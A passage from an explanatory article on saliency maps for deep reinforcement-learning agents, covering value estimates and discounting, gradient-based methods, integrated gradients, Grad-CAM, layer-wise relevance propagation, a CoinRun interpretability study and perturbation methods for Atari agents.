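# Saliency maps for deep reinforcement-learning agents, and how feature importance changes with the distance of the predicted reward

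## Value estimates, discounting and saliency maps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network, and many agents use one to predict future reward. A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of a network's input by how much it influences one of the network's outputs, such as that prediction. Researchers make these maps to find out what an agent's decisions and predictions depend on. Many other methods serve the same purpose, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents.

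### Breakout as a reinforcement-learning problem

In Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score, and the player loses a life when the ball slips past the paddle. People learn the game quickly because they already know how balls bounce. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) asked how a learner could manage without that knowledge, given only the pixels, the paddle and the score. Their answer was the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent built by their company, Google DeepMind.

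At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the game returns a reward and the next observation. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the first version of DQN, in which an observation was a stack of the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single frame is not enough, because a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. Even the stack gives only partial information about the full situation, which researchers call the state. The state also includes whatever the game keeps in memory but does not draw on the screen.

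The reward is the change in score. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring. Bricks in the higher rows of Breakout are worth more points, but an agent trained on these clipped rewards receives the same reward for every brick, so it predicts bricks hit rather than points. Losing the ball does not lower the score. It only reduces the number of bricks the agent can hit afterwards, so an agent that maximized only the next reward would have no reason to save the ball.

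The console draws 60 frames a second and DQN chose a new action on every fourth frame, so a time step lasts about a fifteenth of a second. Forty steps take a little under three seconds of play.

### Return, value and advantage

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A policy may name one action for each observation or give a probability to every action. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

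Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting gives the agent a reason to collect rewards sooner (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*). It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end.

Nobody can know the return in advance, because the game may involve chance and so may the policy. An agent can only estimate its average, or expected value, and there are two common versions of that estimate. The state value is the expected return from the present situation if the agent follows its policy:

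V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The action value is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy after that:

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the difference between the action's value and the state's value. Researchers write all three quantities as functions of the state s, although the network usually receives only an observation of the state.

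Suppose the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, and the action values are 5.0 for moving left, 4.5 for staying put and 3.5 for moving right. If the policy chooses these actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the state value is their weighted average, 0.8 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 4.8. The advantages are +0.2, −0.3 and −1.3, and their average under the same probabilities is zero, as it always is. Most of the 4.8 is common to all three actions and reflects how well the game is going overall. The advantages reflect only what the present choice can change.

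### How far ahead a value reaches

The discount factor γ determines how much of a value estimate concerns the near future. A common setting, γ = 0.99, favors early rewards only mildly. A reward 40 steps away has weight 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, about two thirds the weight of an immediate reward, and the weight falls to a half at about 69 steps.

The same figure answers a second question, which is how much of the whole value lies beyond a given point. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. The part that comes from step 40 onwards is γ⁴⁰/(1 − γ), which is 67. The first 40 steps contribute the other 33. About two thirds of the value therefore lies 40 or more steps ahead, and the result depends heavily on γ:

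| Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward 40 steps away | Steps until the weight halves | Value of a reward of 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 693 | 1,000 |

If the reward is constant and never ends, the second column is also the share of the value that lies 40 or more steps ahead. If the reward stops after 100 steps, the share at γ = 0.99 drops from 67% to 48%. Rewards in real games are less regular. In Breakout they come in bursts, and skilled play can delay them. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. While the agent is still digging, much of the reward that makes its position good is some distance in the future.

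### How a value network learns

A value network is a neural network, or a part of one, that outputs state values or action values. The obvious way to train it would be to wait until the game is over, add up the discounted rewards and correct the prediction. Most agents do not wait, because the definition of the return allows a shortcut. The return from now is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the values must satisfy

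V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The quantity r + γV(s′) is the temporal-difference target. It should be a slightly better estimate than V(s), since it contains one real reward and a prediction from one step closer to the outcome. Training moves V(s) a little way towards it.

Suppose the network outputs 4.8 for the present observation. The agent acts, no brick breaks, and the network outputs 5.0 for the next observation. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 4.95, so training raises the first estimate slightly. If instead a brick breaks and the next output is 4.0, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.0 = 4.96. The two targets are almost equal because, in the second case, the agent has already received the reward for one brick and the network no longer includes it in its forecast.

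This way of learning is slow to carry news backwards. When a brick breaks, the reward directly corrects only the estimate for the step just before. If the ball took 30 steps to fly up from the paddle, the estimate at the paddle improves only after the estimates in between have improved, one after another. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shortened the chain with n-step targets, which add up n real rewards before they fall back on a prediction:

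rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ V(sₜ₊ₙ)

The network still learns partly from its own later predictions. With n = 5 and γ = 0.99, the later prediction has a weight of 0.95 in the target and is the target's only source of information about rewards more than five steps away.

DQN applies this scheme to action values. Its network has one output for each action, and the target for the action taken is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions available at the next step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest output but sometimes moves at random to explore. It stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, so that successive updates do not all come from the same few seconds of the game. The 2013 version averaged 168 points on Breakout, compared with 31 for a human expert and 1.2 for random play.

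In an actor-critic agent, one output, the actor, gives the probabilities of the actions, and another, the critic, gives the state value. In A3C, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016, the two share every layer of the network except the last. After a few steps of play, the agent subtracts V(sₜ) from the n-step target to estimate the advantage. Training makes an action more likely if its estimated advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Once training is over, the actor can play without the critic. This matters when explaining the agent's moves, because DQN chooses actions by their values, whereas the critic's state value shaped the policy during training but plays no part in choosing the next move.

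### Saliency maps and what changes when the output is a value

To see what their 2013 value network had learned, Mnih and colleagues plotted its predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its original level after the enemy had gone. This suggests that the network had learned to associate enemies with points. But the curve shows only when the prediction changed, so it is a guess from the timing that the enemy's pixels caused the jump. A saliency map is meant to measure how much each part of the image affects the prediction.

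The technique comes from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. For a given photograph and class, such as "dog", they ranked the pixels by their influence on the network's score for that class. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they approximated it near the given photograph with a linear model and used the size of that model's weights. Displayed as an image, these importance scores tend to highlight the object, or at least its most distinctive part.

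They also tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, while the winner got 29.9% wrong. This was a respectable result because the winner had trained on the locations of objects and their network had not. It also showed that the maps contained real information about where the objects were.

The same mathematics works for outputs other than class scores. For example, one can feed a Breakout observation into a value network and measure how much each pixel, or the ball, or the paddle, influences V(s) or one of the action values. The resulting picture looks much like the one for the photograph, but it is harder to interpret for at least two reasons.

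A value estimate is a forecast of future reward, and it has no label to check it against, unlike a photograph that someone labeled "dog" before training. Playing on from a frame of Breakout gives only one of many possible returns, and the network usually doesn't see even that during training, because its targets include its own outputs for later frames. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that DQN's targets shift as the network's weights change, whereas the targets in supervised learning are fixed before learning begins. One can test the forecast's accuracy by replaying the game many times from the same frame in an emulator and averaging the returns, but this doesn't show which parts of the frame the forecast should depend on. So when a saliency map highlights an odd patch of the screen, the map may be wrong, the network may have learned something spurious, or the patch may actually help predict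 reward.

The forecast also holds only for a particular policy, whereas the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on who is looking at it. The opening frame of Breakout has a high value for an agent that scores 168 and almost none for one that moves at random. The features that matter in the frame can change as well. The exact position of the paddle makes little difference to the return if the player always reaches the ball in time, but it may decide whether a clumsy player gets any further return at all. A saliency map of a value estimate therefore depends on what the agent will do later, which isn't visible in the frame. DQN's action values estimate the return if the agent always takes the best action from the next step on, even though the agent that produced the data sometimes moved at random.

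An agent's decisions are also harder to explain because the correct explanation depends on how far into the future one looks. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, gives the example of a chess move with several correct explanations, each looking further ahead: the move captures a rook, it exposes the king that the rook was defending, and the resulting attack may lead to checkmate.

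A value estimate combines rewards at all these distances into one number. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. At γ = 0.95, the chest is four steps away and is worth 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26. The drone collects one coin at each of the first four steps, so the coins are worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52. The two values are close, and neither shows that one route gives a single late reward and the other several early ones. Many other reward sequences would produce the same totals.

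A saliency map of the total has the same problem. Take a Breakout frame in which the ball is about to hit a brick and the tunnel at the side of the wall is nearly finished. The ball's position matters for a reward a few steps away, and the tunnel matters for a run of rewards that may not start for several seconds. If a map of V(s) highlights both, it doesn't show which feature matters for which reward, or whether a feature that matters a lot for the distant rewards matters at all for the next one. Finding out would require a separate forecast for each distance and a separate map for each forecast.

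## Saliency from gradients

The cheapest saliency map comes from the rate at which a network's output changes as each pixel changes. For a value network this rate is the derivative ∂V/∂xᵢ, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The derivatives for all the pixels make up the gradient. Near a given observation x₀, the gradient provides a linear approximation of the value, known as a first-order Taylor approximation:

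V(x) ≈ V(x₀) + Σᵢ (∂V/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

This is the local linear model that Simonyan and colleagues used for photographs, with V in place of the class score. Backpropagation computes the derivatives, as it does in training, but with respect to the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed. One backward pass gives all 28,224 derivatives for a DQN observation of four 84-by-84-pixel frames.

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and, for color images, kept only the largest across the color channels. Merging the four frames of an Atari observation in the same way would hide whether the value depends on where the ball is now or on where it was a moment ago. They also differentiated a class's raw score rather than its probability, since the probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. This problem doesn't arise for a value output, which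 has no competing classes.

Researchers soon applied the method to agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2019 survey and critique of saliency maps for agents, credits Wang and colleagues (2016) with the first such maps, for a network with separate value and advantage outputs. In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) wrote out the same Taylor approximation for Q(s,a) and tried it on an agent that was about to go right in Ms. Pac-Man. The map roughly showed the area that mattered, but the researchers could not tell from it which objects were involved or why the agent chose that direction.

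Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, computed saliency maps for an actor-critic agent in the shooting game Doom, using the absolute derivatives of both the value and the policy. In one scenario, the agent earned 100 points for killing a monster and lost a point for every action, and the maps were brightest around the monster. In another, it had to collect medical kits, and the map highlighted a corner with kits and no wall. They concluded that the network had learned something reasonable, but a few plausible maps are weak evidence for that. Because the derivatives are absolute, the maps also don't show whether the monster's pixels raised the predicted reward, as a target would, or lowered it, as a threat would.

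Keeping the derivative's sign is of limited help, because a positive sign means that the value would rise if the pixel were brighter, not that the object there is good for the agent. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes balls. The derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, although both are evidence for "ball". The sign is easier to interpret when objects always have the same color, as in many Atari games, or when the input is a list of numbers such as speeds and distances.

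### A value function with two features

A small example shows what the gradient can miss. Suppose a simplified Breakout agent receives two numbers. The first, x₁, measures how close the ball is to the bricks, from 0 to 1. The second, x₂, is the width of the tunnel at the side of the wall, from 0 to 2 ball-widths. Its value function is

V(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 4 · min(x₂, 1)

A wider tunnel is worth more until the ball fits through, and after that extra width adds nothing.

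With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, the value is 1 + 2 = 3 and the gradient is (2, 4). Moving the ball closer by 0.1 would raise the value by 0.2, and widening the tunnel by 0.1 would raise it by 0.4. The tunnel therefore ranks first by gradient, which seems right.

If the tunnel grows to x₂ = 1.5, the value rises to 1 + 4 = 5, but the gradient is (2, 0). A saliency map of this gradient would leave the tunnel dark, even though closing the tunnel would remove 4 of the 5 units of predicted reward. The derivative is correct, since making the tunnel slightly wider or narrower would not change the value, but it doesn't measure how much the tunnel contributes. This problem is called saturation. It can easily arise in value networks, because small changes in the picture may no longer affect an advantage that is already secure.

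### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps are also noisy, with bright specks scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To check, they changed a photograph so slightly that the two versions looked identical. The network classified every version along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

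M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇V(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel, and reported little improvement beyond 50 samples. Across 200 random images, the researchers found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. But they judged this by eye, and they acknowledged that the specks might accurately show what the network uses. Because a cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful, later researchers turned to checks such as randomizing the network's weights.

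SmoothGrad's formula doesn't require a class score, so it can be applied directly to V. The result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If a pixel's derivative alternates between +3 and −3 across the noisy copies, taking absolute values first gives an average of 3, while averaging first gives 0. V may also be unreliable on the noisy copies, because a speckled Breakout screen never occurs in play and the network hasn't been trained to predict reward from one.

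SmoothGrad does little to correct saturation. In the example, noise with σ = 0.3, which is 15% of the tunnel's range, pushes x₂ below 1 in about 5% of samples. The average derivative for the tunnel is then 4 × 0.048 ≈ 0.19, far below the ball's derivative of 2.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is its total change multiplied by its average derivative along the way:

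IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂V(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the ball's derivative is 2 everywhere on the path, so its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The tunnel's derivative is 4 until x₂ reaches 1, two thirds of the way along, and 0 afterwards. The average derivative is therefore 8/3, and the tunnel's attribution is 1.5 × 8/3 = 4. The two attributions sum to 5, which equals V(x) − V(x′).

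That is no coincidence. Integrated gradients always satisfy this property, called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = V(x) − V(x′)

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in outputs, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points. But satisfying completeness does not show that the split between features is the right one. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while another method that satisfies completeness gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

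Completeness is more useful for a value than for a class score, whose units mean little to most people. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) points out that complete attributions have the same unit as the prediction. The tunnel's attribution of 4 is therefore an amount of discounted reward, and it means the same thing in every frame.

The baseline is harder to choose for a value network than for an image classifier. A black image is a natural choice for a classifier because it contains no objects and the class scores are near zero. A value network has no such neutral input, and it may output any number for a black Breakout screen with no ball, paddle or bricks. Letzgus and colleagues argue that someone explaining a real-valued prediction should choose the reference as part of the question, for example by asking why an item is worth $1,200 rather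 than its usual $1,000.

The choice of baseline can change the attributions completely. Suppose the baseline is a typical moment in the game, with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 1, where the value is 5.6. The current value of 5 is 0.6 lower. Integrated gradients assign −0.6 to the ball, which is further from the bricks than usual, and 0 to the tunnel, which was already wide enough at the baseline.

| Method, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.5 | Ball | Tunnel |
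|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.3 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from (0.8, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |

All five rows are correct calculations for the same network and observation. The last two differ because one accounts for the difference between the value of 5 and 0, and the other for the difference between 5 and 5.6.

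With real pixels, a black baseline also gives no attribution to any pixel that is already black, however much the network depends on it, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero there. Smilkov and colleagues noticed the same problem when multiplying gradients by the image, where a black ball could never show up. In Breakout, the tunnel is a black gap in the wall, so integrated gradients from a black screen can highlight the bricks around it but never the tunnel itself. Using an average frame as the baseline avoids this, but that frame may be a blur that never occurs in the game. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, raise the same objection for weather models and add that even a path between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones.

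### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works at the level of a convolutional layer, where the network has already turned pixels into a set of coarse grids. Each grid, or channel, records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each channel a weight by averaging the output's derivative over all Z positions in the grid:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

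Here y is the output and Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel k at position (i, j). They then add up the channels with these weights and set negative results to zero, an operation called a ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Boxes drawn from these maps on a standard image network had a 56.5% error in locating objects, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. The method needs no retraining, and Saulières lists it among the techniques that researchers have used on agents. Towers and colleagues later applied it to predictions of single future rewards.

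The output y can be any differentiable quantity, including V. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to drop negative regions because they probably belong to other classes, such as a dog in a map for "cat". This reason does not apply to V, because a negative region may be the danger that explains why the value is low. Suppose one channel detects coins and has weight 0.3, another detects hazards and has weight −0.5, and each has activation 2 where its object appears. The coin scores 0.6 and the hazard scores −1.0, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the more important object is missing from the map. Leaving out the ReLU or making a second map for −V fixes this.

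A less obvious problem is that Grad-CAM averages the derivative over positions, so the ball's channel in Breakout gets one weight for the whole screen. A ball about to slip past the paddle has very different consequences from one at the top of the screen, whereas a dog in a photograph is evidence for "dog" wherever it stands. If the derivative is positive in some places and negative in others, the values partly cancel in the average.

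The maps are also coarse. In the kind of network Sobh and Darwish started from, two convolutional layers reduce an 84 by 84 frame to a 9 by 9 grid whose neighboring positions are about eight pixels apart. That resolution is enough to find a region of the wall but not to outline a small ball.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output itself and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron k holds some relevance Rₖ and divides it among the neurons j that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

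Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ, with zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to k. If the network has no bias terms, meaning constants added at each neuron, the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores sum to V. Biases absorb part of the total. In a value network this can matter, because a constant is a convenient place for the network to store the average value of the game.

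LRP is a family of rules, some of which suit classifiers better than value functions. Suppose the last layer computes V = 5 as the sum of +7 from a neuron that responds to the tunnel and −2 from a neuron that responds to a ball heading out of reach. The basic rule assigns these neurons relevances of 7 and −2. A popular variant, α1β0, passes relevance back only through positive contributions, so it assigns them 5 and 0. This omits the ball's negative contribution, and checking the total would not reveal the omission because the relevances still sum to 5.

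Negative values make the problem worse. If the contributions are +2 and −5, then V = −3, and the α1β0 rule assigns all of the −3 to the neuron that raised the value. This rarely comes up in classification, where one normally explains a high score for the winning class.

The saliency map also depends on the rule used for the lowest layer. Under the basic rule, a black pixel contributes nothing and so receives no relevance, just as with a black baseline. For the bottom layers of Atari agents, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists two rules that do not depend on brightness. One distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and the other distributes it equally, so both can give relevance to an empty patch of screen.

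LRP is still used for agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes LRP maps as typically sharper than gradient maps and less computationally demanding than methods that run the network many times on altered inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to LRP because it gave different explanations for two small networks they had built to compute exactly the same function, whereas gradients and integrated gradients gave the same explanation for both. So two value networks that agree on every observation could have different LRP maps.

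LRP also offers no obvious way to choose a reference value. Letzgus and colleagues illustrate why one might want to choose one with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100 and another 900. The bidders share the credit for the price roughly equally when it is measured from zero, but only the higher bidder contributes when it is measured from the seller's minimum of 1,000. Subtracting 1,000 from the network's output changes a bias but barely changes the explanation, so they either retrain the network around the chosen reference or rewrite its last layers. Similarly, if most of the value V reflects how well the game is going overall, an explanation measured from zero will mostly be about that.

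Higgs and colleagues compared these methods on a network they trained to make short-term forecasts of Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the correct scores for each type of method. The methods fell into three groups: plain gradients, methods with a built-in baseline such as LRP, and methods with a chosen baseline such as integrated gradients. Signed scores from the first two groups were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02), but the correlation reached 0.35 when they ignored the sign. Absolute values can therefore make methods look more alike than they are. They also found that the network's explanations could be furthest from the true dynamics where its forecasts were best. The system has only three variables, far fewer than the inputs from an Atari screen, but the task resembles value prediction because the output is a real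 number about the future.

### The CoinRun study

The most detailed use of these ideas on a value output is a 2020 study of an agent that plays CoinRun. In this platform game, the agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The agent receives a single 64 by 64 color image, with its speed painted into the top left corner, and has no memory of earlier frames. One network outputs both the state value and the probabilities of nine actions. The researchers trained the agent for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed roughly one level in 200.

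The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin. With γ = 0.999, a delay of 100 steps lowers the bonus's weight by only about 10%. This makes the value unusually easy to interpret as the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced slightly for the time it will take.

The researchers used integrated gradients but applied them to a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers. If A(x) is that layer's activations and F is the rest of the network, then V(x) = F(A(x)), and the attribution is

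A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The baseline is a layer with no activity, and the attributions sum to V(x) − F(0). They found that F(0) was of the same order as the average value, so the scores roughly explain why a situation is better or worse than usual. They kept the sign and displayed positive attribution as good news and negative attribution as bad news.

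To reduce a hidden layer's many channels to a few patterns, they collected attributions from a few thousand observations, separated the positive and negative parts, and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the data as a sum of a small number of patterns. To see what a pattern responded to, they looked at the image patches that activated it most. In one version, the four patterns corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. The result was a saliency map with a color for each type of object.

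The map helped them find errors. They searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the value had predicted. At one such moment, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. They used the map to trace the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which had activated the coin pattern. At another, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own gray-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw pattern. A real buzzsaw was also in the picture, but most of the effect came from the agent's figure. A map of absolute values would have shown a bright spot in both cases, but not that one raised the value and the other lowered it. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's play.

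The signs of the attributions did not always make sense. In one frame, the buzzsaw pattern had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it. The researchers' best guess was that this happens because some features nearly always appear together. If coins and long walls both mark the end of a level, and the end should add 2% to the value, the network can add 1% for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. The predictions are almost the same, but in the second case the wall has negative attribution even though it marks the end of the level. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most of the patterns had large positive and negative attributions at once, and the researchers had no good explanation.

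To test whether the patterns really did what their labels suggested, they edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer receive the buzzsaw pattern. They then ran the original and the edited agents on 10,000 levels each:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw pattern removed | Left-moving-enemy pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
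| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold, and other failures hardly changed. Removing the enemy pattern was slightly less precise because failures from right-moving enemies also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn around. After the buzzsaw edit, the agent could still partly detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

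Changing the network and measuring what happens gives much stronger evidence than a map that looks right. Strictly, though, this tests the patterns and not the size of their attributions to V, because the value and the actions both depend on the edited layer, and the agent runs into a buzzsaw because of its actions.

The researchers also trained an agent on only 100 levels. It finished more than 99.9% of those but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how much time was left, and the patterns behind the estimate responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. Such an estimate can be accurate on familiar levels because, when success is nearly certain, the time left is enough to predict the value. With 500 steps to go the value is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, and with 100 to go it is 0.90. Scenery that marks the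 agent's progress then predicts the reward better than a nearby enemy does.

Two of the researchers rated what share of the patterns made sense. Their ratings ranged from 4% to 53% for agents trained on 100 levels, and from 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. They took this as support for the idea that varied training produces features people can understand, but called the idea highly unproven. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

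### Value gradients as part of training

If an agent's value depends on irrelevant scenery, one might use the saliency map to correct the agent during training. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues did this in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by adding two tasks to the training of an actor-critic agent whose critic outputs action values.

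They computed a gradient map of Q(s,a), using a version of backpropagation that discards negative gradients, and turned it into a mask M that keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. One task penalizes the network if its output changes when the other pixels are blacked out:

L = (Q(s,a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

For the other task, they blended the observation with an unrelated photograph and trained the network to predict the original mask from the blended image. This encourages the network to keep track of the important pixels when the background changes.

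They trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, against a plain background. Then they replaced the background with videos and, in a harder version, replaced the ground and shadows too. In the harder version, their agents scored 748 on average, compared with 468 for the best earlier method and 126 for the ordinary agent. Adding only the penalty raised the ordinary agent's score to 362, adding only the prediction task raised it to 375, and adding both raised it to 747. Adding the penalty to the prediction task helped only when the scenery changed. Against the original background, agents scored 938 with both and 940 with the prediction task alone.

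The masks were clearly useful, but the scores are not evidence that the first maps were faithful. The penalty trains the network to rely on whatever the mask keeps, so the maps become more accurate partly because the network changes to fit them. Bertoin and colleagues note that the method assumes the initial maps are reasonably good. If an early map left out a hazard, the same penalty would train the network to ignore that hazard.

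Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar mask for agents that train before anyone has specified a reward. Such an agent learns successor features ψ, the expected discounted sums of features of future states. A list of weights z, one for each feature, describes a later task, and the action value is then Q = ψᵀz. Without good guidance, the networks tended to depend on parts of the image unrelated to how the body moves.

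The method takes the gradient of Q with respect to the pixels and keeps the pixels with the largest gradients, masking the rest. It then trains the image encoder, on both the full and masked images, to predict the next state from the current image and the action, and to infer the action from two successive states. Across 16 tasks, the complete system beat the best earlier method by 13% for a walking figure, 33% for a four-legged one and 11% for a running one, and was about level with it for a robot arm.

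Part of that gain came from a new way of choosing actions, so the effect of the masks is clearest in a test on the walking figure, where Sun and colleagues varied only the weight of the masked predictions. The average score was 341 with a weight of 0, 439 with 0.5 and 396 with 1. They attribute the drop at a weight of 1 to an overly narrow focus on the highlighted pixels, which leaves out information about how the body moves.

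## Saliency from changing the input

Another way to find out whether a value network uses part of an observation is to remove that part, run the network again and see how much the output changes. Such a change to the input is called a perturbation. This method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so the same program works for any agent, even one whose weights are secret. However, it requires another run of the network for every region, whereas a gradient map needs a single backward pass.

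Removing a feature can reveal importance that the gradient misses. In the earlier saturation example, the tunnel had a gradient of 0, but closing it completely lowers the value from 5 to 1, so the tunnel scores 4. Moving the ball as far as possible from the bricks lowers the value from 5 to 4, so the ball scores 1. But narrowing the tunnel only from 1.5 to 1.2 ball-widths leaves the value at 5, so the tunnel scores 0.

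The score therefore depends on what replaces the original input. The choice is difficult for images because no pixel brightness means "unknown", and the network may respond to the black, grey or blur itself.

### Blurring one spot at a time

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method for agents. Saulières lists it among ten works that explain agents by perturbing images, and three of the other nine build directly on it. The agents in the 2018 paper were actor-critic networks trained with A3C. At each time step, an agent received one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels, and a recurrent layer kept a memory of earlier frames.

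To alter a frame I around the pixel (i, j), the method first makes a copy A of the frame with a Gaussian blur of 3 pixels' standard deviation. It then blends this copy into the original through a mask M, a bell-shaped spot centered on (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The blurred copy dominates at the center of the spot and has almost no weight far from it. If the mask peaks at 1, the copy's weight is 0.61 five pixels from the center and 0.14 ten pixels away. Centering the spot on the ball smears the ball's few bright pixels into the surroundings, which Greydanus and colleagues describe as adding uncertainty about where the ball is.

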